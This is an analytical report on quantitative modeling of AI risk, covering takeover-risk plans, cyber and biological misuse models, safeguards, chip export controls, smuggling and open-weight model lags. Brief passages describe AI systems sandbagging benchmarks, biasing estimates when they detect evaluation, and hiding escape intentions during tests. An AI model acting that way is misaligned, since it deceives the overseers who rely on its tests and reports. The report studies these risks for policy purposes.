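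Another objection is that these rankings focus more on takeover by AI than on takeover by people. Charbel Raphael puts the chance of extreme concentration of power, loss of democracy or a gradual loss of human influence at about 40 percent, and of a direct takeover by scheming AI at about 10 percent. The policy analyst Séb Krier warns that governments could use the transparency in Plan A to expand their power. Its authors reply that the plan gives more companies in more countries access to frontier AI, and that American officials already have strong powers over AI companies. Transparency would make those powers more visible, they say.

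Methods of slowing companies down also differ in how easily a government could abuse them. The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best option if governments use it well but the easiest to misuse, since officials could favor one company by influencing an assessor's judgment, and nobody could prove the judgment was biased. Compute floors apply to every company equally, and auditors can check them.

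Lifland's estimates allow for some of these dangers. If a great future requires avoiding an AI takeover, his figures imply that the chance of a great future, once takeover is avoided, is 40 percent in Plan D and 58 percent in Plan A. Marsh expects Plan B to concentrate power much more than Plan A, because leaders can claim that national security requires secrecy and exclusive access to the best models. A government that looked only at takeover risk would choose Plan B (50 percent) over Plan C+ (55 percent), although Lifland gives both a 25 percent chance of a great future.

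## Quantitative models of misuse and of safeguards

The figures for takeover risk under Plans A to E were direct judgments. Researchers who study *misuse*, meaning deliberate harm by people using AI, break the problem down much further. They estimate the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how often an attempt succeeds and how much damage a successful attempt does. Crime statistics supply some of these numbers and experiments can test others, so misuse models are the most developed use of decomposition in AI risk.

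### Six steps from a scenario to a number

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a six-step method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

Modelers begin by choosing scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, standard lists of attackers, targets and methods give 560 combinations. The modelers keep nine that are realistic, have been common and seem likely to change with AI. In one of the nine, skilled criminal groups attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, which locks a company's data until the company pays.

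Next, they divide the scenario into parameters:

expected yearly harm = N × A × p × D.

N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a success. p is the product of the probabilities of up to 14 steps, each conditional on the one before. N × A × p is the expected number of successes a year, which for a rare catastrophe is the yearly hazard.

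Smaller steps are easier to judge, but experts who judge only the listed steps may leave out routes they would have included if they had judged the whole. The modelers therefore stop dividing a step when they have data on how often it succeeds but not on how attackers do it.

The third step is to estimate the harm without AI. For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues assume 10 groups that each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4 percent chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per success. This gives 128 successful attacks and $102 million in harm a year. The data are poor, since published averages for ransom payments differ by a factor of about five. As a check, they scale the scenario up to all the criminals in this business and get about $600 million a year in ransoms, reasonably close to a published figure of $813 million for 2024.

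The modelers then choose an indicator of AI capability, usually a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). They rank its tasks by difficulty and select about five, from easy to hard.

In the fifth step, experts estimate what each parameter's value would be if a given task were the hardest that an AI model could reliably solve. They follow the *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method. Each expert first works alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their answers to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, but they don't have to agree. Afterward, each gives a revised estimate, and the organizers combine these mathematically.

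Finally, a computer simulates the result many times. In each run it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's ranges and multiplies these values. This preserves each expert's general optimism or pessimism, whereas the simulation in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* mixed different people's answers.

### The ransomware estimates

The table compares the values without AI to estimates for attackers with full use of the best AI of October 2025:

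| Parameter | Without AI | With AI, most likely value | With AI, 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 12 | 4 to 58 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $703,000 | $279,000 to $1.84 million |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30 percent | 34 percent | 12 to 63 percent |
| Ransom if the victim pays | $550,000 | $627,000 | $192,000 to $1.14 million |

Multiplying the most likely values for the steps of the attack gives a chance of success of about 11 percent, up from 6.4 percent. If each group still made 200 attempts, the yearly harm would be about $240 million, a little more than double the figure without AI. Most of the increase comes from the higher chance of success.

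The range of estimates is much wider than the increase. Varying only the number of groups over its range produces estimates from about $75 million to $1.2 billion. The chance of success at one necessary step of the attack ranges from 10 to 92 percent. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

These values also come from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which simulated five cybersecurity experts. Nine human experts judged the same scenario and expected AI to increase the harm by far more, in some cases over ten times as much. The other eight scenarios have only the model's estimates.

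AI increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. It appeared to reduce the harm in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's explanation was that AI tools would hinder very skilled attackers, but part of the reduction seems to be an artifact of the method. The model's ranges were often narrower than the human-reviewed ones for the case without AI, which cut off the extreme values that had raised the average.

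### From a benchmark score to a probability

An earlier pilot shows that linking a benchmark to a parameter is the weakest step. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts about one parameter, the chance that a criminal group succeeds in creating malware to attack a large company. Professional forecasters had estimated this chance at 25 percent without AI. In a two-hour online workshop, the experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles. The fastest human team had solved the easiest task in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours.

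The experts thought the models of early 2025 would raise the chance of success to between 30 and 35 percent, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40 and 65 percent. The organizers had divided the experts into two groups, and the second range is wide because the groups disagreed. For the second-hardest task, final estimates in one group were 55 to 60 percent, while both experts remaining in the other gave 33 percent.

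The first group thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. The second group thought puzzles are isolated problems, whereas real attacks are messy and few people know how to use a model well in them. More puzzles would not settle the disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend experiments that measure how much AI helps people with realistic tasks.

Only seven experts answered every question in the pilot, and the organizers dropped two who had misunderstood it. Some participants also felt pushed to give higher numbers because each task was harder than the last.

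### How a policy changes a parameter

The pilot's estimates assume that the attackers have full access to the model. A policy that restricts access reduces the share of attackers for whom this is true. If a share a of attackers have access, the average chance of success is

a × p(with AI) + (1 − a) × p(without AI).

The five final estimates for the second-hardest task average about 48 percent. Criminal groups without AI succeed 25 percent of the time, so if safeguards kept the model from 70 percent of groups, the average chance of success would be 0.3 × 48 + 0.7 × 25, or about 32 percent. Multiplying 48 percent by 0.3 gives 14 percent, which is too low because an access policy can remove only the harm that AI adds.

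Murray and colleagues suggest such an access factor but leave it out of their own model, because determined attackers could get around the safeguards of even the best models. The cyber models therefore estimate how access affects harm, but not how much any policy would reduce access. To estimate that reduction, a government would need separate evidence, such as tests of how often skilled people defeat a safeguard and whether they could download a comparable model instead.

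A rule can also make one step of an attack harder. If sellers of synthetic DNA must screen customers and orders, an attacker may fail to get the material. If every attack requires that step, halving its chance of success halves the number of successful attacks, whatever the other parameters are.

The benefit shrinks if attackers have another route. As an invented example, suppose one route works 60 percent of the time and another works 50 percent. An attacker who can try both, with independent chances, succeeds 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80 percent of the time. A rule that halves the first route's chance of success lowers this only to 65 percent. An attacker who can try only one route would switch to the second, so their chance would fall from 60 to 50 percent. In both cases, the rule prevents less than a fifth of successful attacks.

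The cyber models also leave out how defenders would respond. Defenders use AI too, for example to find weaknesses before criminals do, so an access limit that kept a model from both criminals and defenders could reduce the harm by less than calculated, or even increase it.

### Forecasts of biological risk with and without safeguards

Too few attacks with biological weapons have occurred to supply the data for a model like the one for ransomware, so the best-known estimates are conditional forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 biorisk study, experts and 22 superforecasters considered 13 levels of AI capability. The experts' median estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 rose from 0.3 to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus, the median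 estimates were 1.25 percent without safeguards and 0.4 percent with jailbreak protections and DNA screening.

The safeguards correspond to a hazard multiplier of about 0.32. They remove about nine tenths of the risk that the capability adds (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). The effect is very large, but the safeguards are demanding. AI companies would have to protect their frontier models against jailbreaks and keep them proprietary so that nobody could download them, and major economies would have to require the screening. A law that covered only some models or sellers could achieve much less.

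Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them by April 2025. The experts had forecast that this would raise the yearly risk to about 1.5 percent. But when the institute surveyed a different panel later in 2025, the median forecast for a slightly broader kind of outbreak was still 0.3 percent.

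The later panel may have been less worried to begin with, or may have counted on safeguards. People may also find a milestone less alarming once it has happened than they expected. If so, conditional forecasts overstate how much risk a new capability adds, and therefore how much a safeguard can remove.

### Testing a parameter in the laboratory

That later survey accompanied a randomized trial, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory, including three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

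Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the results with forecasts that 77 people had made beforehand:

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12 percent | 27 percent |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8 percent | 16 percent |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30 percent | 40 percent |
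| Actual result | 6.6 percent | 5.2 percent |

The difference between the two groups in the trial was not statistically significant. The percentages correspond to 5 successes among 76 people and 4 among 77. With so few successes, the results are roughly consistent with AI having any effect from cutting the success rate by almost four fifths to nearly tripling it. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but not against a moderate one.

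Before the trial, a panel that trusted the median forecast would have set the AI multiplier for novices' success at 27/12, or 2.25. Suppose it gave that figure a log-error of 0.5. The trial's own estimate is about 0.8, with a log-error of about 0.65. Averaging the two on a logarithmic scale, with more weight on the more precise one, lowers the multiplier to about 1.5. The panel should also lower its estimate of novices' success without AI, which was nearly twice the actual result.

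The forecasters changed their estimates of overall risk only slightly. When 65 of them answered again, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Their answers about a hypothetical 2026 repeat of the trial help explain why the change was small. Their median forecast was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7 percent if 25 percent did, and 1.3 percent if half did.

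This response curve is much flatter than a model based only on novices would predict. If all the risk came from novices, five times as many successes would mean five times the risk, or 1.5 percent. The three points fit better if about 0.2 percentage points of the risk do not come from novices. That part could come from attacks by trained scientists and from laboratory accidents, which the survey's definition of a human-caused outbreak includes. A safeguard that stops only novices could not remove it.

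The trial tested models from mid-2025. A multiplier near 1 was reasonable for those models but would be a poor guide to current ones, which are far more capable. After seeing the result, forecasters expected 7 percent of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030. These forecasts may also be wrong, since the earlier panel expected o3's performance on the virology test to come years later than it did.

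One panel underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would improve, and the other overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory. In a model that multiplies the two judgments, these errors would partly cancel, so the total could look right even though both inputs were wrong. Correcting only one of them would then make the total wrong.

### Scarce experts and language models as substitutes

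A full model needs far more estimates than these surveys collected. The ransomware model has ten uncertain parameters and five levels of capability for each, so every expert must give 50 sets of estimates and do so twice. This can take up to a month of part-time work. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. One of the nine gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because they had overlooked the starting figure.

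At the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 22 specialists discussed whether others could fill the gap. One possibility is superforecasters, who came closest to the results of the laboratory trial. The virologists were furthest off, but the groups were small and the differences could be due to chance. The workshop participants doubted that generalists could judge highly technical steps, such as how much a particular AI skill helps with one part of a cyberattack.

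Language models are much cheaper than human experts and can produce thousands of estimates. In the ransomware scenario, their probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. Their estimates also varied less than the humans' did, perhaps because the same model simulated all five experts. In some cases they predicted less help from an AI that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense if that AI can also solve all the easier ones.

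A language model's agreement with human experts is only weak evidence of accuracy, since the experts could be wrong too. Relying on language models is also circular, because they would be estimating the danger of systems like themselves. They might even bias their answers deliberately as they become better at recognizing when someone is evaluating AI. The workshop report recommends combining the models' estimates with human oversight and testing them where the true answer is known.

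### Dependence and missing validation

AI skills tend to improve together, so an AI model that helps with one step of an attack probably helps with the others. But most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent. Tying each parameter to a benchmark score captures part of this dependence, because a higher score raises several parameters at once.

The models still omit some links, such as a direct one in the cyber models between the chance of success and the number of attackers. Easier crimes should attract more criminals. If AI doubled the chance of success and that doubled the number of attackers, the harm would quadruple.

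The benchmark is a source of correlated error. If testers don't bring out everything a model can do, or the model deliberately performs badly, every estimate based on the model's score will be too low. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that this uncertainty could matter more than any other parameter.

Researchers can't compare a model's final estimate for catastrophes with events, but they can test individual steps, as the laboratory trial did, and publish their predictions beforehand. Some cyber predictions are also specific enough to check. One of the models predicts that ransomware attacks per group will rise substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws. Security companies should be able to see a rise that large, but it would be hard to attribute to AI because criminals, defenses and AI models are all changing at once.

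The models could still help a government choose between policies. Two risk models might give very different figures for yearly damage but both estimate that screening prevents more harm than limiting access. The workshop's participants considered such agreement useful even when the totals are unreliable. They were more cautious about using the totals to declare a system safe, because totals based on a few scenarios leave out part of the danger and so tend to underestimate it.

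### Why loss of control is harder to divide

The SaferAI researchers think their six-step method can work for loss of control too, because such a catastrophe would also involve an actor, a series of steps and measurable harm. This is true in principle, but loss of control lacks several things that make misuse tractable to model.

Analysts can model misuse by starting from known attacks, such as cybercrimes committed before AI, and estimating how much AI changes each parameter. This method doesn't work for an AI takeover, because the chance of one without AI is zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. Experts must instead estimate every value from scratch. Misuse models have the same problem with entirely new kinds of attack.

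Cybersecurity specialists also have a detailed, widely accepted list of the steps attackers use, based on real incidents. There is no such list for loss of control, and an AI system more capable than its overseers might find a route that no expert had listed. It might also adapt when a step failed, so a safeguard that blocked one route could have little effect on total risk.

Loss of control is also harder to study by experiment than misuse. In a misuse trial, researchers can give some novices an AI model and others only the internet, and the novices have no reason to hide their skill. But a system that would try to escape control might behave well during the test, which would make the estimates too low when the danger was greatest.

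For the licensing law in the earlier example, these models could therefore improve the estimate of the multiplier for access to dangerous capabilities, which applies to the misuse hazard of 0.05. They would do little to improve estimates of the speed, competition and safety-research multipliers, which apply to the takeover hazard of 0.20.

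## Measured effects of policies already in force

Researchers can count chips, measure the time gap between rival models and check which companies file reports, but they can't observe how much a policy has changed the chance of an AI takeover. These measurements help estimate how much a policy changes a channel, which is the first judgment in a decomposed estimate. The best data concern US export controls on AI chips. The Commerce Department began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and has since tightened and loosened the rules several times.

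### Chinese computing power under the controls

Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. The gap is even wider between the largest sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the number of chips at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. They counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the servers could use. They put the campus's computing power at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

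Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to the export controls, which also cover chipmaking machines. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Nvidia to produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) claims that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia, which implies a gap of more than 200 times. The two figures may refer to different years, but a panel shouldn't treat either as settled.

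The gap also has causes other than the policy, so its size does not measure the policy's effect. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed Chinese labs' shortage of compute to both export controls and limited capital. American companies would probably have outspent their Chinese rivals even without the controls.

Forecasts of what would happen if export controls were loosened give a rough idea of how much the controls limit China's computing power. In January 2026, the United States began to consider licenses for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip, which it had previously blocked. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that selling the maximum of 890,000 chips would raise China's total processing power by over 250 percent above its projected 2026 baseline. On that estimate, keeping the ban would leave China with less than 30 percent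 of the compute it could otherwise have. The innovation policy think tank IFP (2026) estimates that the licensing rule could allow sales of up to a million chips, about four times what China could make itself that year.

Both figures describe what the rule would permit. Actual sales could be much lower, because removing a control doesn't necessarily restore the trade it stopped. For example, when the United States lifted its ban on the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier controls, China restricted imports of it.

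### Smuggled and rented chips

The controls also created a large black market. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute, so smuggling increased what China had from legal imports and its own factories by about half.

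Epoch AI also decomposed its estimate of how many chips were smuggled into China, using two methods. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents reported as diverted in indictments and news stories, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how many chips each one sells. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. This agreement is reassuring, though both methods use some of the same news reports. The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. If investigators catch 10 percent of it, the total is eight times as large as if they catch 80 percent.

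Tighter controls seem to have encouraged smuggling. The estimate of smuggled computing power for 2025 is about three times the one for 2024, and Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to rule changes such as the H20 ban of April 2025. But the number of smuggled chips rose by only about two thirds. The rest of the increase came from smugglers moving to more powerful chips, which they might have done under the old rules anyway.

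Trade statistics are also consistent with chip smuggling to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. For 2026, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, put the value of suspicious shipments at $11 billion or more. Smuggling does not explain all of any such mismatch, because China records where a server was made while Taiwan records where it was sent. The statistics also include ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues think many of the servers in the suspicious shipments were AI servers because their average price was around $400,000.

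Chinese companies could also rent American chips in data centers outside China, which was generally legal. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule against this on November 16, 2026. Until then, even a perfect count of the chips in China would have understated the compute available to Chinese developers.

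### Chinese chip production

The controls reduce China's access to chips now but give it more reason to make its own, according to experts quoted in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026). Data on this second effect are harder to interpret. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that domestic companies' share of China's AI chip market would reach 50 percent in 2026, but that share can rise without any extra production. If China made 20 chips and imported 80, and the controls cut imports to 20, the domestic share would rise from 20 to 50 percent even though China still made only 20 chips.

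Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares two policies the United States could follow. Under a "transactional" policy, Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, the United States blocks smuggling, renting and H200 sales. The table shows how many times as much compute the United States would have as Chinese companies in 2030:

| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
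|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement widens the gap in both columns. But if it also causes Chinese production to grow quickly, the relevant comparison is between a transactional policy with slow growth and strict enforcement with fast growth. The gap in 2030 is 5 in both cases, so the faster growth would have canceled the whole benefit by then. Strict enforcement would still double the gap in 2027, from 6 to 12, so it looks much better to someone who expects the most dangerous period to come soon.

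The same export controls may therefore lengthen the American lead for a few years but shorten it later. They may also make a future treaty harder to verify, since inspectors would have to find hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers had hidden. A panel that gave the controls a single multiplier for "development speed" would miss both problems.

### Distillation and cheaper training

Chinese developers can also make up for a shortage of chips by distilling American models. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory (2026) describes millions of requests to models such as Claude and GPT since at least late 2024, many sent through intermediaries that hid who was asking. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy, and say it has significantly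 shortened their development times and reduced their training costs.

Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that distillation could make the chip controls less effective. It draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, so it doesn't rely only on US government claims.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless, threatened countermeasures, and described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). In July, the ministry had already claimed that many American companies distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). The ministry's reply is mostly about whether distillation is legitimate. Estimating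 the effect of chip controls depends on how much distillation helps, and it could help a lot even if everyone does it.

Distillation is cheap, so it would be attractive even without export controls, and only part of it is a side effect of them. Stopping distillation could slow Chinese companies even if they kept all their chips.

The evidence on efficient training is similarly mixed. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million. The run used H800s, chips that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market with slower connections between them to comply with the first controls. DeepSeek's engineers redesigned the training process to work around the slower connections, which is a good example of a restriction encouraging efficiency. But developers everywhere were making training cheaper, and the US agencies say DeepSeek used distillation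 for V3, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the saving came from each cause.

### Open-weight models

An access law that covers only closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, works until an *open-weight* model becomes as capable. Developers of an open-weight model publish its parameters, so anyone can download it, run it and remove its safeguards.

Several groups have measured how long open models take to match closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes the best open model's score on an index of general ability and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached it. Epoch AI does much the same with its own index, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading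 Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes hacking tests on short tasks and on simulated company networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a later estimate for hacking.

| Source and measure | Date | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
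| Mozilla, length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | July 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed, but long-term trends are hard to establish. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. All these figures exclude models that companies have built but not released.

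If open models trail closed ones by only four to seven months, a policy that covers only closed models has a very limited effect. Suppose a new hacking capability adds a constant hazard for five years, and a law keeps criminals from using it in any closed model. If an open model has the same capability after four to seven months, the law prevents only 7 to 12 percent of the added hazard, a multiplier of 0.88 to 0.93. The law would have to keep the capability from criminals for 18 months to reach 0.7, the access multiplier in the licensing-law example.

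The delay is more valuable if defenders use it to fix weaknesses, which is also AISI's view, but they have little time. In an Epoch AI test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

Open models also have weak safeguards against misuse. An earlier version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a SaferAI evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. One safeguard in the biorisk forecasts was keeping frontier models proprietary, which helps much less if a free model is only a few months behind.

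Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in 2026 and decided against it. A ban on American companies alone would have changed little, at least for now. By Raschka's measure, the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese and 93 days behind, while the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, is 177 days behind.

In the same data, the number of frontier actors depends on the cut-off. If a frontier actor must have a model no more than two months behind the best public model, neither model's developer would count. With a cut-off of four months, only Moonshot AI would count, and with six months both would. A panel that estimates how a law changes the number of frontier actors should set the cut-off first.

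### Reporting rules for training runs

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs that used more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. In September 2024, the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finalized it when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Developers reported to the government in confidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the requirement made any developer more careful.

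State and EU laws now impose some similar requirements on developers of large AI models. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and to assess and reduce their serious risks. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of models above 10^26 operations to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. It doesn't require advance notice of a training run. The June 2026 federal order on frontier AI relies on voluntary cooperation.

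Publishing a safety framework is the easiest behavior to check. But the number of frameworks today is weak evidence that the laws changed what companies do, because the practice was already spreading before the laws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published one by May 2024, and 16 companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul that month.

A better test would be to look for training runs that stop just short of a compute threshold, as economists look for incomes just below a tax bracket. This requires knowing how much compute each model used, which the leading companies mostly keep secret. Reporting rules may do little to reduce risk directly, but they could provide data for judging other policies if governments publish some of what they collect.

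### Spending on safety

There is much less public data on safety spending than on chips. Company accounts normally combine safety with other research, and the shares of compute in formal models are assumptions, such as the 5 percent in Gan's model.

OpenAI made one of the few specific promises in July 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on controlling superintelligent AI. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that year that the team had never received the compute. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the pledged compute would soon have become a small share of the company's total. If the total grew tenfold, the share would fall from 20 percent to 2 percent. A law requiring companies to spend a share of their compute on safety would need to specify which year's compute the share is based on.

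To show whether safety spending changes after a new policy, companies could publish how many people, how much money and how many chip-hours they devote to safety each year. They would need a common definition that separates research on controlling future systems from routine work such as filtering harmful requests, and a separate category for safety work that also improves capabilities. Auditors could check the figures. Companies would have to start publishing before the policy took effect, so that later figures could be compared with earlier ones.

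### The missing comparison

Better data would still not show how much compute China would have without export controls. Researchers have tried several ways around this problem, but none is fully convincing for chip controls.

One approach is to look at what changes just after an event. In November 2026, the month of the new rule on renting chips, Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly for a year. An analyst quoted in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) blames the chip controls for the delays. But a smuggling scandal involving Nvidia broke the same month, and Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, so we can't tell from the timing how much of the delay the rule caused. Tao also cites a CNBC report that tighter access to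 chips and limits on distillation could widen the gap between Chinese and American models through 2027. Raschka's method could test that prediction, but it couldn't separate the effects of the two measures.

The timing of an event is better evidence of a policy's effect when the response is immediate and has no other obvious cause. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to disable its Mythos and Fable models had a very clear effect on access. But it lasted 18 days and involved one company, so it is weak evidence of what a permanent law would do.

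Comparing companies or countries can be even more misleading. Export controls limit which chips Moonshot AI can buy but not which chips Amazon can buy, yet Amazon's best open model is about three months further behind the frontier. This gap is more likely due to other differences between the companies, such as how much effort they put into open models, than to export controls making companies faster.

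Following Chinese companies over time doesn't help much either. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the closed frontier at release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The controls didn't stop China from approaching the frontier, which fits the view in Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that chip controls alone won't prevent China from developing advanced AI. They may still have slowed China down, since the lag might have disappeared entirely without them.

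The November 2026 rule could allow a better estimate. It should hurt Chinese companies that rented foreign chips more than those that relied on Huawei's. If the first group's models slipped by five months over the next year and the second group's by two, the three-month difference would be a reasonable first estimate of the rule's effect on the companies that rented. That estimate would probably be too low, because companies that lost their rented chips would compete for Huawei's, delaying the second group too.
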